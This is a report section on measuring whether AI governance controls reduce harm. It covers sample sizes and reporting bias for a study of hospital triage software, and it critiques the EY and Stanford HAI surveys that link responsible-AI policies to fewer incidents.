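The United States has only about 6,000 hospitals, too few for a study of the patient-sorting software to rely on serious incidents. The study could instead count near misses, such as heart attacks that the software ranked too low but a nurse caught. If 10% of systems had a near miss in a given period and the control cut this to 8%, 3,200 systems per group would be enough to detect the difference. This works only if the control reduces both near misses and real harm.

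These figures hold only if every incident is reported. If hospitals in both groups reported only half of their incidents, the study would need about 70,000 systems per group instead of 35,000. Unequal reporting is worse because it can reverse the result. If hospitals with the control reported every incident because they were looking for them, while the others reported half, researchers would see incident rates of 0.8% with the control and 0.5% without it. They would conclude that the control increased incidents by 60%, when it actually prevented a fifth of them.

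The formula also treats each system as independent, but hospitals that buy the same product share its faults. If 100 hospitals use each product and their results have a correlation of 0.05, the study needs about six times as many hospitals (1 + 99 × 0.05).

### Surveys that link governance to fewer incidents

Surveys avoid one problem with incident databases by including companies that report no incidents. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) anonymously surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than \$1 billion in annual revenue. In *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, it reports that companies with a defined set of responsible-AI principles had experienced "30% fewer risks" than those without. Companies that had lost more than \$10 million to AI risks had on average 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at those that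 had lost \$1 million or less.

EY sells assurance and advice on AI, so it gains if executives believe that AI governance benefits their companies. This doesn't make the figures false, but the survey has other weaknesses. The same executive described both the company's governance and its losses, and an executive who is proud of the company may overstate its governance and understate its losses. Only 12% of the executives matched the right controls to five AI risks in EY's test, which makes their accounts of their companies' controls less reliable. The survey also has the same selection problem as the certification studies, and it covers only one point in time.

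It is also unclear how closely the "risks" correspond to harm. The most common one, which 57% of companies reported, was failing to comply with AI regulations. A company with a strong compliance department should do better on that measure even if its products harm just as many people. Harm to patients that costs the vendor nothing would not appear in its reported losses.

In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, but in a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025. The surveys covered different companies, but much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted. Stanford HAI used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment, while EY's categories included missed sustainability goals.

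A quarter of respondents in the Stanford HAI survey credited responsible-AI policies with reducing incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. This is their opinion, since they couldn't observe what would have happened without the policies. A sceptic could point out that, in the same survey, the share of organisations without any such policy fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, while the share reporting incidents stayed at 8%. Neither result shows whether the policies reduced incidents, because organisations may also have used AI more or become better at noticing incidents.

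Insurers could provide better evidence, because they have to examine a loss before paying for it and have no reason to overstate the quality of their customers' governance. To compare customers with and without a control, they would also need to record how much each customer used AI.
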